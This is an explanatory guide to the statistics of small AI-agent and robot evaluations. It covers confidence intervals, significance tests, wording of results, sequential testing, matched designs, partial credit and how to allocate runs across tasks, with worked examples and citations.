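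Two models can get different results when each is compared with a threshold, even if the data don't show that the models differ from each other. Suppose one model succeeds in 4 of 10 runs and another in 0 of 10. We can conclude that the first model's success rate is above 10%, but we can't tell whether the second's is. Fisher's test comparing the two gives a p-value of 8.7%, so the models may not differ.

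### What the data support without a rate

When both answers are no, ten runs still support some definite statements. One genuine success shows that the agent can complete the task, and one failure shows that it doesn't complete it every time, provided the failure came from the agent and not from a broken test environment. A score from 1 to 9 out of 10 therefore supports both statements, and for many readers the main finding is that the agent can do the task, but not reliably every time.

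A large enough gap between two models' scores justifies saying that the models differ, even when neither success rate is known well. If one model succeeds in all ten runs and another in none, the lower limit of Newcombe's interval for the true difference is 61 percentage points, and it is fair to write that "the models differ widely." If the scores are 8 and 2, the lower limit is only 16 points, so the models differ but may not differ widely.

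The transcripts also show where the agent stopped in each run and what it was doing at the time, which is often the most useful part of a small evaluation.

### Reading transcripts as evidence

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's text, its commands and the output it received. An automated grader may record only that a run failed. Jin and colleagues note that, for their robots, success and failure totals can't show whether a failure was caused by perception, planning or control of contact with objects.

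Good qualitative readings start with categories that two people would apply the same way. In their simulated robot tests, Chen and colleagues counted three kinds of physical error: picking up the wrong object, putting an object in the wrong place, and getting stuck, which they defined as the robot's hand making no progress for more than ten seconds. They also recorded whether the robot recovered. The robot-control model alone made such an error in 86 of 90 attempts and recovered in 11 of those 86. The full system, in which a language model supervises the control model and other tools, made such an error in 70 of 90 attempts and recovered in 38 of those 70. The full system's success rate alone wouldn't show that it both made errors in fewer attempts and recovered from them more often.

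Readers can usually agree on where a run stopped, but deciding why it stopped takes more interpretation. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) illustrates how much this can matter. Four language models read conversations and rated the personality of one speaker. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the consistency of a single rater was 0.87 for broad traits that show in how people talk, but only 0.49 for the tendency to resist being told what to do. Judging why an agent failed is probably more like rating that tendency than rating the broad traits. Having two readers judge the reasons separately, without knowing which model produced each run, would at least show how much the reasons depend on the reader.

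Readers should also go through the successful runs. If an agent misreads a date format in all six of its failed runs but also in three of the four successful ones, the misreading may not be what caused the failures. A stronger check is to restart the agent from just before the mistake, supply the correct format, and see whether it succeeds.

Counts from transcripts have the same uncertainty as any other counts. If an agent got stuck at the login page in 3 of 10 runs, the exact interval for how often it gets stuck there is again 7% to 65%. Those three runs show that the login page can stop the agent, but ten runs are too few to show that it is the most common obstacle unless nearly every failure happens there.

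Printed excerpts also need care, because readers can easily take a single vivid run as typical. Jin and colleagues label their photo sequences as demonstrations of each task and warn readers not to treat them as evidence that any tested model succeeded. An evaluator who prints part of a transcript should likewise explain how they chose it.

### Words that imply a rate or a ranking

Many ordinary words imply more than ten runs can support. The numerical meanings in this table are rough, since there is no agreed standard for how often an agent must succeed to do a task "reliably".

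| Wording | What it implies | What ten runs would need to show | Supported alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reliably completes" | A true rate above about 90% | Impossible, since 10 out of 10 allows 69% | "completed all ten runs" |
| "usually completes" | A true rate above 50% | 9 or 10 successes | "completed 7 of 10 runs" |
| "rarely completes" | A true rate below about 10% | Impossible, since 0 out of 10 allows 31% | "completed 1 of 10 runs" |
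| "cannot complete" | A true rate of zero | Impossible | "completed none of ten runs" |
| "outperforms" | A higher true rate than another model | A detectable gap, such as 8 against 3 | "completed 6 runs, compared with 3" |
| "performs on par with" | Nearly equal true rates | Impossible, since even two scores of 0 allow a 28-point gap | "ten runs each did not separate the models" |

The alternatives are all in the past tense because "completed" describes only the runs the evaluator saw, while "completes" describes the agent's behaviour in general. This change removes many overclaims, though "can complete" is fine after one genuine success.

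"On par" is the easiest of these to miss because it sounds modest. When Fonseca and colleagues tested whether models rated conversations more favourably if the same model had produced them, they found a small, non-significant difference. They describe this as an absence of evidence for the effect, not evidence against it, and note that their design had little chance of detecting an effect that small. This is a good way to report any comparison that finds no significant difference.

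### How recent papers word small samples

Fonseca and colleagues' main study has fewer than ten observations per model. Four language models, all superseded by late 2026, each advised the same seven simulated people who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. Another model judged from the conversations how each person's stress and mood had changed.

Average stress fell with all four advisers, but after correction for multiple tests the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1. Fonseca and colleagues explicitly declined to infer from this that the advisers differ. They compared the four directly, found no significant difference in stress or mood, and reported that the advisers were "not distinguishable" on these measures.

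They then described what the advisers had in common. All four wrote too much, talked more than they listened, and offered solutions before exploring the person's situation. This finding is useful without a ranking. Their statement that the models "failed alike" goes a little too far, though, because Mistral Medium jumped to solutions about 4.3 times per conversation and the others at most once on average. They also called behaviours that never appeared in an adviser's conversations a "true absence". That is accurate for those seven conversations, but the exact interval for 0 out of 7 extends to 41%.

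In robotics, Chen and colleagues were similarly careful when they declined to rank three versions of their system, as described earlier. Jin and colleagues are less consistent. They describe results from an extended set of robot tasks as showing which tasks are hard. Folding a cardboard box, for example, was harder than wiping a table or folding clothes. They don't present these results as a controlled ranking of models, partly because developers had trained the systems differently.

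The same paper reports that, in ten trials each, Wan 2.2 reached 100% at plugging in a cable, "outperforming" Vidar at 70% and Genie Envisioner at 0%. The data support the claim that Wan 2.2 outperformed Genie Envisioner, but comparing its 10 successes with Vidar's 7 gives a Fisher p-value of 0.21. The paper also reports that robots trained inside two world models made 25% and 30% progress at lifting a bottle, "substantially outperforming" a baseline at 10%. Over ten trials, the 15-point difference between 10% and 25% equals the progress of one and a half complete lifts.

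Jin and colleagues publish intervals for the cable task in an appendix, but their main text makes a stronger claim than the appendix supports. Evaluators can avoid this by checking every comparative word in the abstract and results against the final table.

### A results paragraph, before and after

The following example is invented. Three models each tried ten times to move a company's records from an old database to a new one. Before the runs, the evaluators had decided that any model with a true success rate above 10% would need extra access controls. A first draft of the results might read:

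> Model A reliably completes the migration, with a success rate of 70%. It outperforms Model B (40%), which struggles to convert the tables. Model C cannot perform the task and needs no extra controls.

Nearly every claim in the passage is unsupported. Model A failed three times, and its interval extends down to 35%. The gap between A and B could easily be chance. The most serious error is in the last sentence, which exempts Model C from a safety measure because it failed all ten runs, even though its true success rate could be as high as 31%.

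A table with the evidence would look like this:

| Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval | Where failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 34.8% to 93.3% | Converting tables: 2; final check: 1 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 12.2% to 73.8% | Converting tables: 5; final check: 1 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0% to 30.8% | Converting tables: 10 |

> *Caption:* Results on one database migration task, with ten runs per model in the same week. All runs used the same prompt, scaffold version and limit of 5 million tokens. A run succeeded if every record matched the original in an automated comparison. A reference solution passed this comparison, and two readers found no shortcuts in the successful runs. The same readers identified the stopping points separately and agreed on all 19. The Clopper-Pearson intervals are for each model on this task alone and do not test differences between models. Models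 are listed alphabetically.

The caption is long, but each part answers a question that a careful reader would otherwise have to ask. The results paragraph can then be fairly short:

> Model A completed the migration in 7 of 10 runs and Model B in 4 of 10. Both can do the task under these conditions, and the intervals for both success rates lie above the 10% threshold for extra controls. Model C failed all ten runs, but its success rate could still be above the threshold. Model A succeeded significantly more often than Model C (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.3%, below the 1.7% limit for three comparisons). The differences between Model B and the other two were not significant. Of the 19 failed runs, 17 stopped while converting tables. In nine of its ten runs, Model C repeated the same failing command until it ran out of tokens.

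The revised version states firm conclusions where the data support them. It applies the policy to two models, names one difference between models and identifies the step where most runs failed. The evaluators still have to decide whether to apply the extra controls to Model C as a precaution or pay for more runs.

An abstract has room for only one sentence, such as "Model A completed the migration in 7 of 10 runs, Model B in 4, and Model C in none."

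## What would it take to settle a comparison that ten runs leave open?

Ten runs each can't show whether a model that scores 6 out of 10 is better than one that scores 3. More runs can, and an evaluator can estimate how many are needed before running any. The number is often large, but some experimental designs get more information from each run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The calculation starts from two true success rates, p₁ and p₂, that the evaluator wants to be able to tell apart. With p̄ for their average, the number of runs per model is:

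n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, because the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, because the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of experiments to find a significant difference.

For true rates of 30% and 60%, the two square roots are 0.704 and 0.671. The numerator is (1.379 + 0.564)², or 3.77, and dividing by 0.3² gives 42 runs per model. The table shows the number of runs for other pairs of rates, with the cost at $85 a run.

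| True success rates | Runs per model | Cost for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | $1,700 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | $7,140 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | $16,490 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | $60,520 |

Halving the gap between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The formula uses a normal approximation. Fisher's exact test is stricter and requires somewhat more runs, about 49 per model to distinguish success rates of 30% and 60%.

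Estimating a single rate also takes many runs. For a 95% interval of plus or minus ten points, the number needed is 1.96² × p(1 − p)/0.1², where p is the success rate. That is about 100 runs when p is near 50%.

The gap to put into the formula is the smallest one that would change a decision. The gap observed in the first ten runs is often larger than the true gap. If the models that scored 3 and 6 have true rates of 40% and 55%, the evaluator needs 173 runs of each, and the 42 calculated from the observed gap will probably be too few to detect the difference.

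### Coding agents that took dozens of runs to separate

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each pairing of coding agent and model 52 times on one task, far more often than most evaluators do. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, which is a continuous measure instead of a pass or fail.

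They estimated the runs needed with a common shortcut, 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)². For comparison, the last column of the table converts each gap into success rates near 50%.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Runs needed on each side | Similar gap in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller one | 0.9 | 21 | 44 points |
| Two agents on the larger model | 0.6 | 39 | 32 points |
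| Two agents on the smaller model | 0.4 | 113 | 19 points |

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say that these counts are illustrations, not general requirements. The agent rows use the widest gap they observed on each model, which makes settling a comparison look easier than it would be for one chosen in advance. With only three runs of each pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons.

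A team that only wants one good program needs far fewer runs. Making three attempts and keeping the best one that followed the rules raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by using the larger model. Checking that runs followed the rules was essential, because ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke them, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

### Why adding runs until the result is clear goes wrong

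Adding runs until a gap becomes significant raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose two models score 3 and 6 out of ten, and the evaluator does ten more runs with each, tests all twenty together, and adds another ten if the result is still unclear. Each test is another chance for luck to produce a significant gap, and the evaluator stops as soon as one appears. For normally distributed data, testing at the 5% level after each of two equal batches gives a false alarm 8.3% of the time. With five batches it is 14%.

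Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of such practices, notes that the harm depends on how often researchers check the results and how much data they add between checks. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, simulated the extreme case of testing after every new measurement. Even with a limit of 25 per group, the false alarm rate exceeded 25%. The estimated gap is also too large, since the researcher stops when chance has pushed the groups apart. In surveys that Albers cites, 37% of ecologists and 56% of American psychologists admitted to doing this at least once.

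*Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* argues that the usual warnings against adding data after seeing a result are overstated. If researchers add data only when the p-value is already close to the threshold, false positives increase modestly and only up to a limit. That is a fair point about a p-value of 6%, but it doesn't help much with scores of 3 and 6 out of ten, where Fisher's p-value is 37%.

Adding runs is harmless if the decision to add them didn't depend on the result. An evaluator can also treat the first ten as a pilot and test only the new runs. Planning the tests in advance and making each one stricter wastes fewer runs. In an example from Albers, testing halfway and again at the end with a p-value threshold of 2.9% each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If an evaluator had planned 20 runs per model this way, the experiment would stop after the first ten if the scores were 2 and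 8, which give a Fisher p-value of 2.3%, but would continue if they were 3 and 6.

### How a sequential test decides when to stop

A *sequential test* lets the evaluator check the results after every run. STEP, which Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025 for comparing robot policies, is designed for small numbers of pass-or-fail trials. The evaluator sets the acceptable false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials per policy beforehand.

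The trials then run in pairs, one for each policy. After each pair, the two running scores fall into one of three regions, which determines whether to stop and conclude that the new policy is better, stop and conclude that the old policy is better, or continue. If the scores are still in the "continue" region at the limit, the test returns no decision.

STEP's stopping regions are computed before the first trial. The method divides the 5% false-alarm allowance evenly over the possible trials, so with a limit of 50, the allowance grows by 0.1 percentage points with each pair of trials and reaches only 1% after ten pairs. For each number of trials, the program calculates how likely each pair of scores would be across a range of true rates that the two policies might share, leaving out experiments that would already have stopped. It then makes the stopping regions as large as possible without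 exceeding the allowance at any of those rates. Stopping early therefore requires a more lopsided result than a single test at ten runs would. Snyder and colleagues also confirmed that repeating Barnard's test after every trial, with no such allowance, produces too many false alarms.

In one experiment, a robot folded a towel successfully 56% of the time after brief training and 92% after longer training. STEP stopped after 19 trials of each policy with a limit of 50, and after 23 with a limit of 500, so the higher limit added only four trials per policy. But when a policy succeeded 59% of the time under one condition and 68% under another, 100 trials under each condition produced no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimated that such a gap would require a limit of about 500, close to the 448 that the fixed-size formula gives.

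STEP's headline saving of up to 32% of trials is relative to other sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two rivals. A fixed plan of 500 per task would have used 1,500, but that number was chosen without knowing the gaps between policies, so the saving against it is not very informative. On one of the three tasks, STEP was slower than a rival, taking 131 trials compared with 125.

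*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a sequential test from the 1940s to check whether an AI agent has got worse after an update. The test returns pass, fail or inconclusive, and Bhardwaj reports that it needs 78% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials. Bhardwaj estimates that the fixed-size test takes about 100 trials per scenario to catch a 10-point drop. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, each fixed-size check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

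Sequential tests suit robots, which do one trial at a time. For an evaluator who can run forty agents in parallel overnight, stopping early saves money but takes longer, so they might prefer one or two planned looks at the data. Stopping early still exaggerates the observed gap, so the number of trials at which the test stopped belongs next to the scores.

### Matched starting conditions

Another way to reduce the number of runs needed is to test both models from the same starting conditions. If each run of a network attack begins from a different randomly generated network, one model may get easier networks by chance and look better than it is. Testing both models on each network prevents this.

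*McNemar's test* is the standard test for matched pass-or-fail results. It ignores the pairs in which both models succeed or both fail, since they contain no information about which is better, and looks only at pairs with one success. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to get that success. With b pairs won by one model and c by the other, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives the approximate version of the test:

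(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With few pairs, it is just as easy to calculate the exact p-value by treating each pair as a coin toss. Five wins to none gives 6.25%, and six to none gives 3.1%.

Matching the two agents' runs doesn't settle a comparison that ten runs leave open. A difference can be significant under McNemar's test only if the scores are at least six successes apart, whereas Barnard's test on unmatched runs needs a gap of only four or five. Scores of 3 and 6 are three apart, so the difference can't be significant under either test, whichever runs succeeded.

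Matching the two models' runs by starting condition helps when there are more runs. Suppose the true success rates are again 30% and 60%, and the better model succeeds from every starting condition where the weaker one does. About 25 matched pairs then give 80% power, compared with 42 unmatched runs per model. If the models' successes turn out to be unrelated, the evaluator needs about 45 pairs, only about three more runs per model than without matching.

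Miller shows where the gain comes from: pairing helps to the extent that both models find the same items hard. If their scores on each item vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves, which is worth as much as doubling the number of items. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

If every run starts from an identical state, pairing the first run of one model with the first run of the other achieves nothing. However, conditions such as server speed can still change from day to day, and alternating the two models on the same day keeps a slow day from counting against only one of them.

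Repeating a matched task doesn't create more pairs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks with three runs each. Its author averaged the repeats into one score per task for each configuration, which left five paired observations instead of fifteen.

### Scoring progress instead of pass or fail

Giving credit for partial progress can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder et al., 2026) measures how much faster a comparison goes with graded scores. Its sequential test, N-SCORE, accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed.

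The test keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, it multiplies the total by 1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score). The test may adjust ξ, which is between 0 and 1, using earlier runs but not the current pair. If the new policy is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore stops when the total reaches 20. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.4 higher in every pair, each pair multiplies the total by 1.2, and the test stops after 17 pairs.

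Snyder and colleagues applied this to existing results from robots doing household tasks, which other researchers had graded with six to eight levels of partial credit.

| Setting | Fixed plan | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 5 tasks | 2,000 runs | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots, 5 tasks | 500 runs | 376 | 286 |

Partial credit reduced the number of runs by 70% in simulation and 43% on real robots compared with the fixed plan. An older test that also accepts graded scores needed slightly fewer runs on the real robots (260), so most of the gain comes from the grading, not from N-SCORE. For cutting an apple, 50 pass-or-fail trials of each policy did not settle the comparison, but graded scores settled it after 29. One task in each setting stayed undecided with either kind of score.

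Graded scores, though, measure how far each agent gets on average, not how often it finishes. They therefore suit a developer choosing between two designs better than a safety team that needs to know how often an attack succeeds. The evaluator also has to set the credit for each subtask before seeing the runs, because anyone who sets it afterwards can favour either agent.

### Letting cells inform one another

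The methods so far estimate each cell's success rate from that cell's runs alone. *Partial pooling* also uses the runs in the table's other cells. A *hierarchical model* does this by assuming that the cells' true success rates come from a common distribution, estimating that distribution from all the cells, and using it as the prior for each one.

Suppose twelve models each try a task ten times. One scores 0, four score 3, three score 4, three score 5 and one scores 9. The average is 4. If all twelve had a true rate of 40%, chance alone would give the scores a variance of about 2.4. The actual variance is 4.36, so the models' true rates probably differ, but by less than their scores do.

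A beta distribution with parameters 4 and 6 reproduces the average and the variance. Using it as a prior is like adding four imaginary successes and six imaginary failures to every cell. A score of 0 out of 10 becomes 4 out of 20, or 20%, and a score of 9 out of 10 becomes 13 out of 20, or 65%.

| Score | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% interval | Wilson interval for the cell alone |
|---|---|---|---|
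| 0 out of 10 | 20% | 6.1% to 39.6% | 0% to 27.8% |
| 4 out of 10 | 40% | 20.3% to 61.6% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| 9 out of 10 | 65% | 43.5% to 83.7% | 59.6% to 98.2% |

Extreme scores are partly luck, and pooling corrects for this by moving each estimate toward the group average. Here each estimate moves halfway because the prior counts for as much as the ten real runs. With 100 runs and the same prior, 90 successes would give 85%, so the group average would matter much less. If the prior is right, pooling reduces the typical error of an estimate from about 15 percentage points to 10.

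The calculation assumes that we know nothing in advance that distinguishes the models and that their true success rates cluster around one value. Both assumptions can easily fail for agents. If the model that scored 0 can't do the task at all, its pooled interval is wrong, because it starts at 6.1%. Agents often succeed either almost always or almost never, so their rates can form two clusters, and pooling then pulls both towards the middle, where few of the true rates lie.

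Pooling is most worrying when a new model is much stronger than the rest. Mythos Preview was the first to complete the 32-step simulation, so pooling its 3 out of 10 with its predecessors' zeros would have made a new capability look like a fluke. The pooled estimate also depends on which other models are in the table, and adding a few obsolete ones would lower it further. Twelve cells also leave the prior uncertain, which a full hierarchical model accounts for but the shortcut above doesn't.

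For benchmarks with many questions, the hierarchical model that NIST tested estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. Analysts have some ways to check its extra assumptions. Its estimates also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the language models. If the table keeps the raw counts, readers who doubt the grouping can ignore it.

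### More runs or more tasks?

An evaluator with 100 runs to allocate could run ten tasks ten times each or a hundred tasks once each. The table gives the standard error under each plan, assuming that the average success rate is 50% and that 30% of the variance in outcomes lies between tasks, as in the agent benchmarks described earlier.

| Plan | One task with a 50% success rate | Average on these tasks | Average on similar tasks |
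|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 15.8 points | 4.2 points | 9.6 points |
| 25 tasks, 4 runs each | 25.0 points | 4.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 35.4 points | 4.2 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 50.0 points | 4.2 points | 5.0 points |

For a claim about similar tasks, spreading the same number of runs over more tasks always gives a more precise estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* calculates that 100 tasks with four runs each have a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with forty runs each. This assumes five times as much variance between tasks as within them, a higher ratio than the paper reports for any of its own agents. If 30% of the variance is between tasks, the figure used here, the standard error is still 61% lower.

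Repeating the same questions brings quickly diminishing returns. In an example by Miller where difficulties are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance. Ten answers would reduce it by 60%, and no number of answers could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

In a comparison on a fixed benchmark, only the noise between runs matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 software tasks typically takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts per agent, and they support a claim about those 500 tasks only. A claim about similar tasks also has error from the choice of tasks, which repeating the runs doesn't reduce. For one of the agents, this adds a standard error of about 1.9 points, though comparing two agents on the same tasks cancels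 part of it.

Estimating an average over fixed tasks doesn't require the same number of runs on each task. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a small pilot on every task, followed by more runs on those with the most variable outcomes. If two tasks have true success rates of 50% and 2%, splitting 100 runs 78 to 22 instead of evenly lowers the variance of the estimated average by 24%. The rule for combining the pilot with the later runs has to be fixed in advance to avoid bias. A pilot can also mislead, because a task with no successes in a few runs would appear to have no variance and would get hardly any more runs.

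*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed completed benchmarks to see how few tasks would have led to the same decision as the full set. The number depended on how the decision was defined. Deciding whether model A beats model B by some margin can take a different number of tasks from deciding whether B beats A.

These formulas leave out the cost of building tasks. With 84 runs, an evaluator could run two models 42 times each on one simulated network and have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Running both models once on each of 42 different networks would give about the same chance or a better one, because the runs would be matched, and the result would apply to networks of that kind in general. But someone would have to build 41 more networks, which could easily cost more than all the runs.
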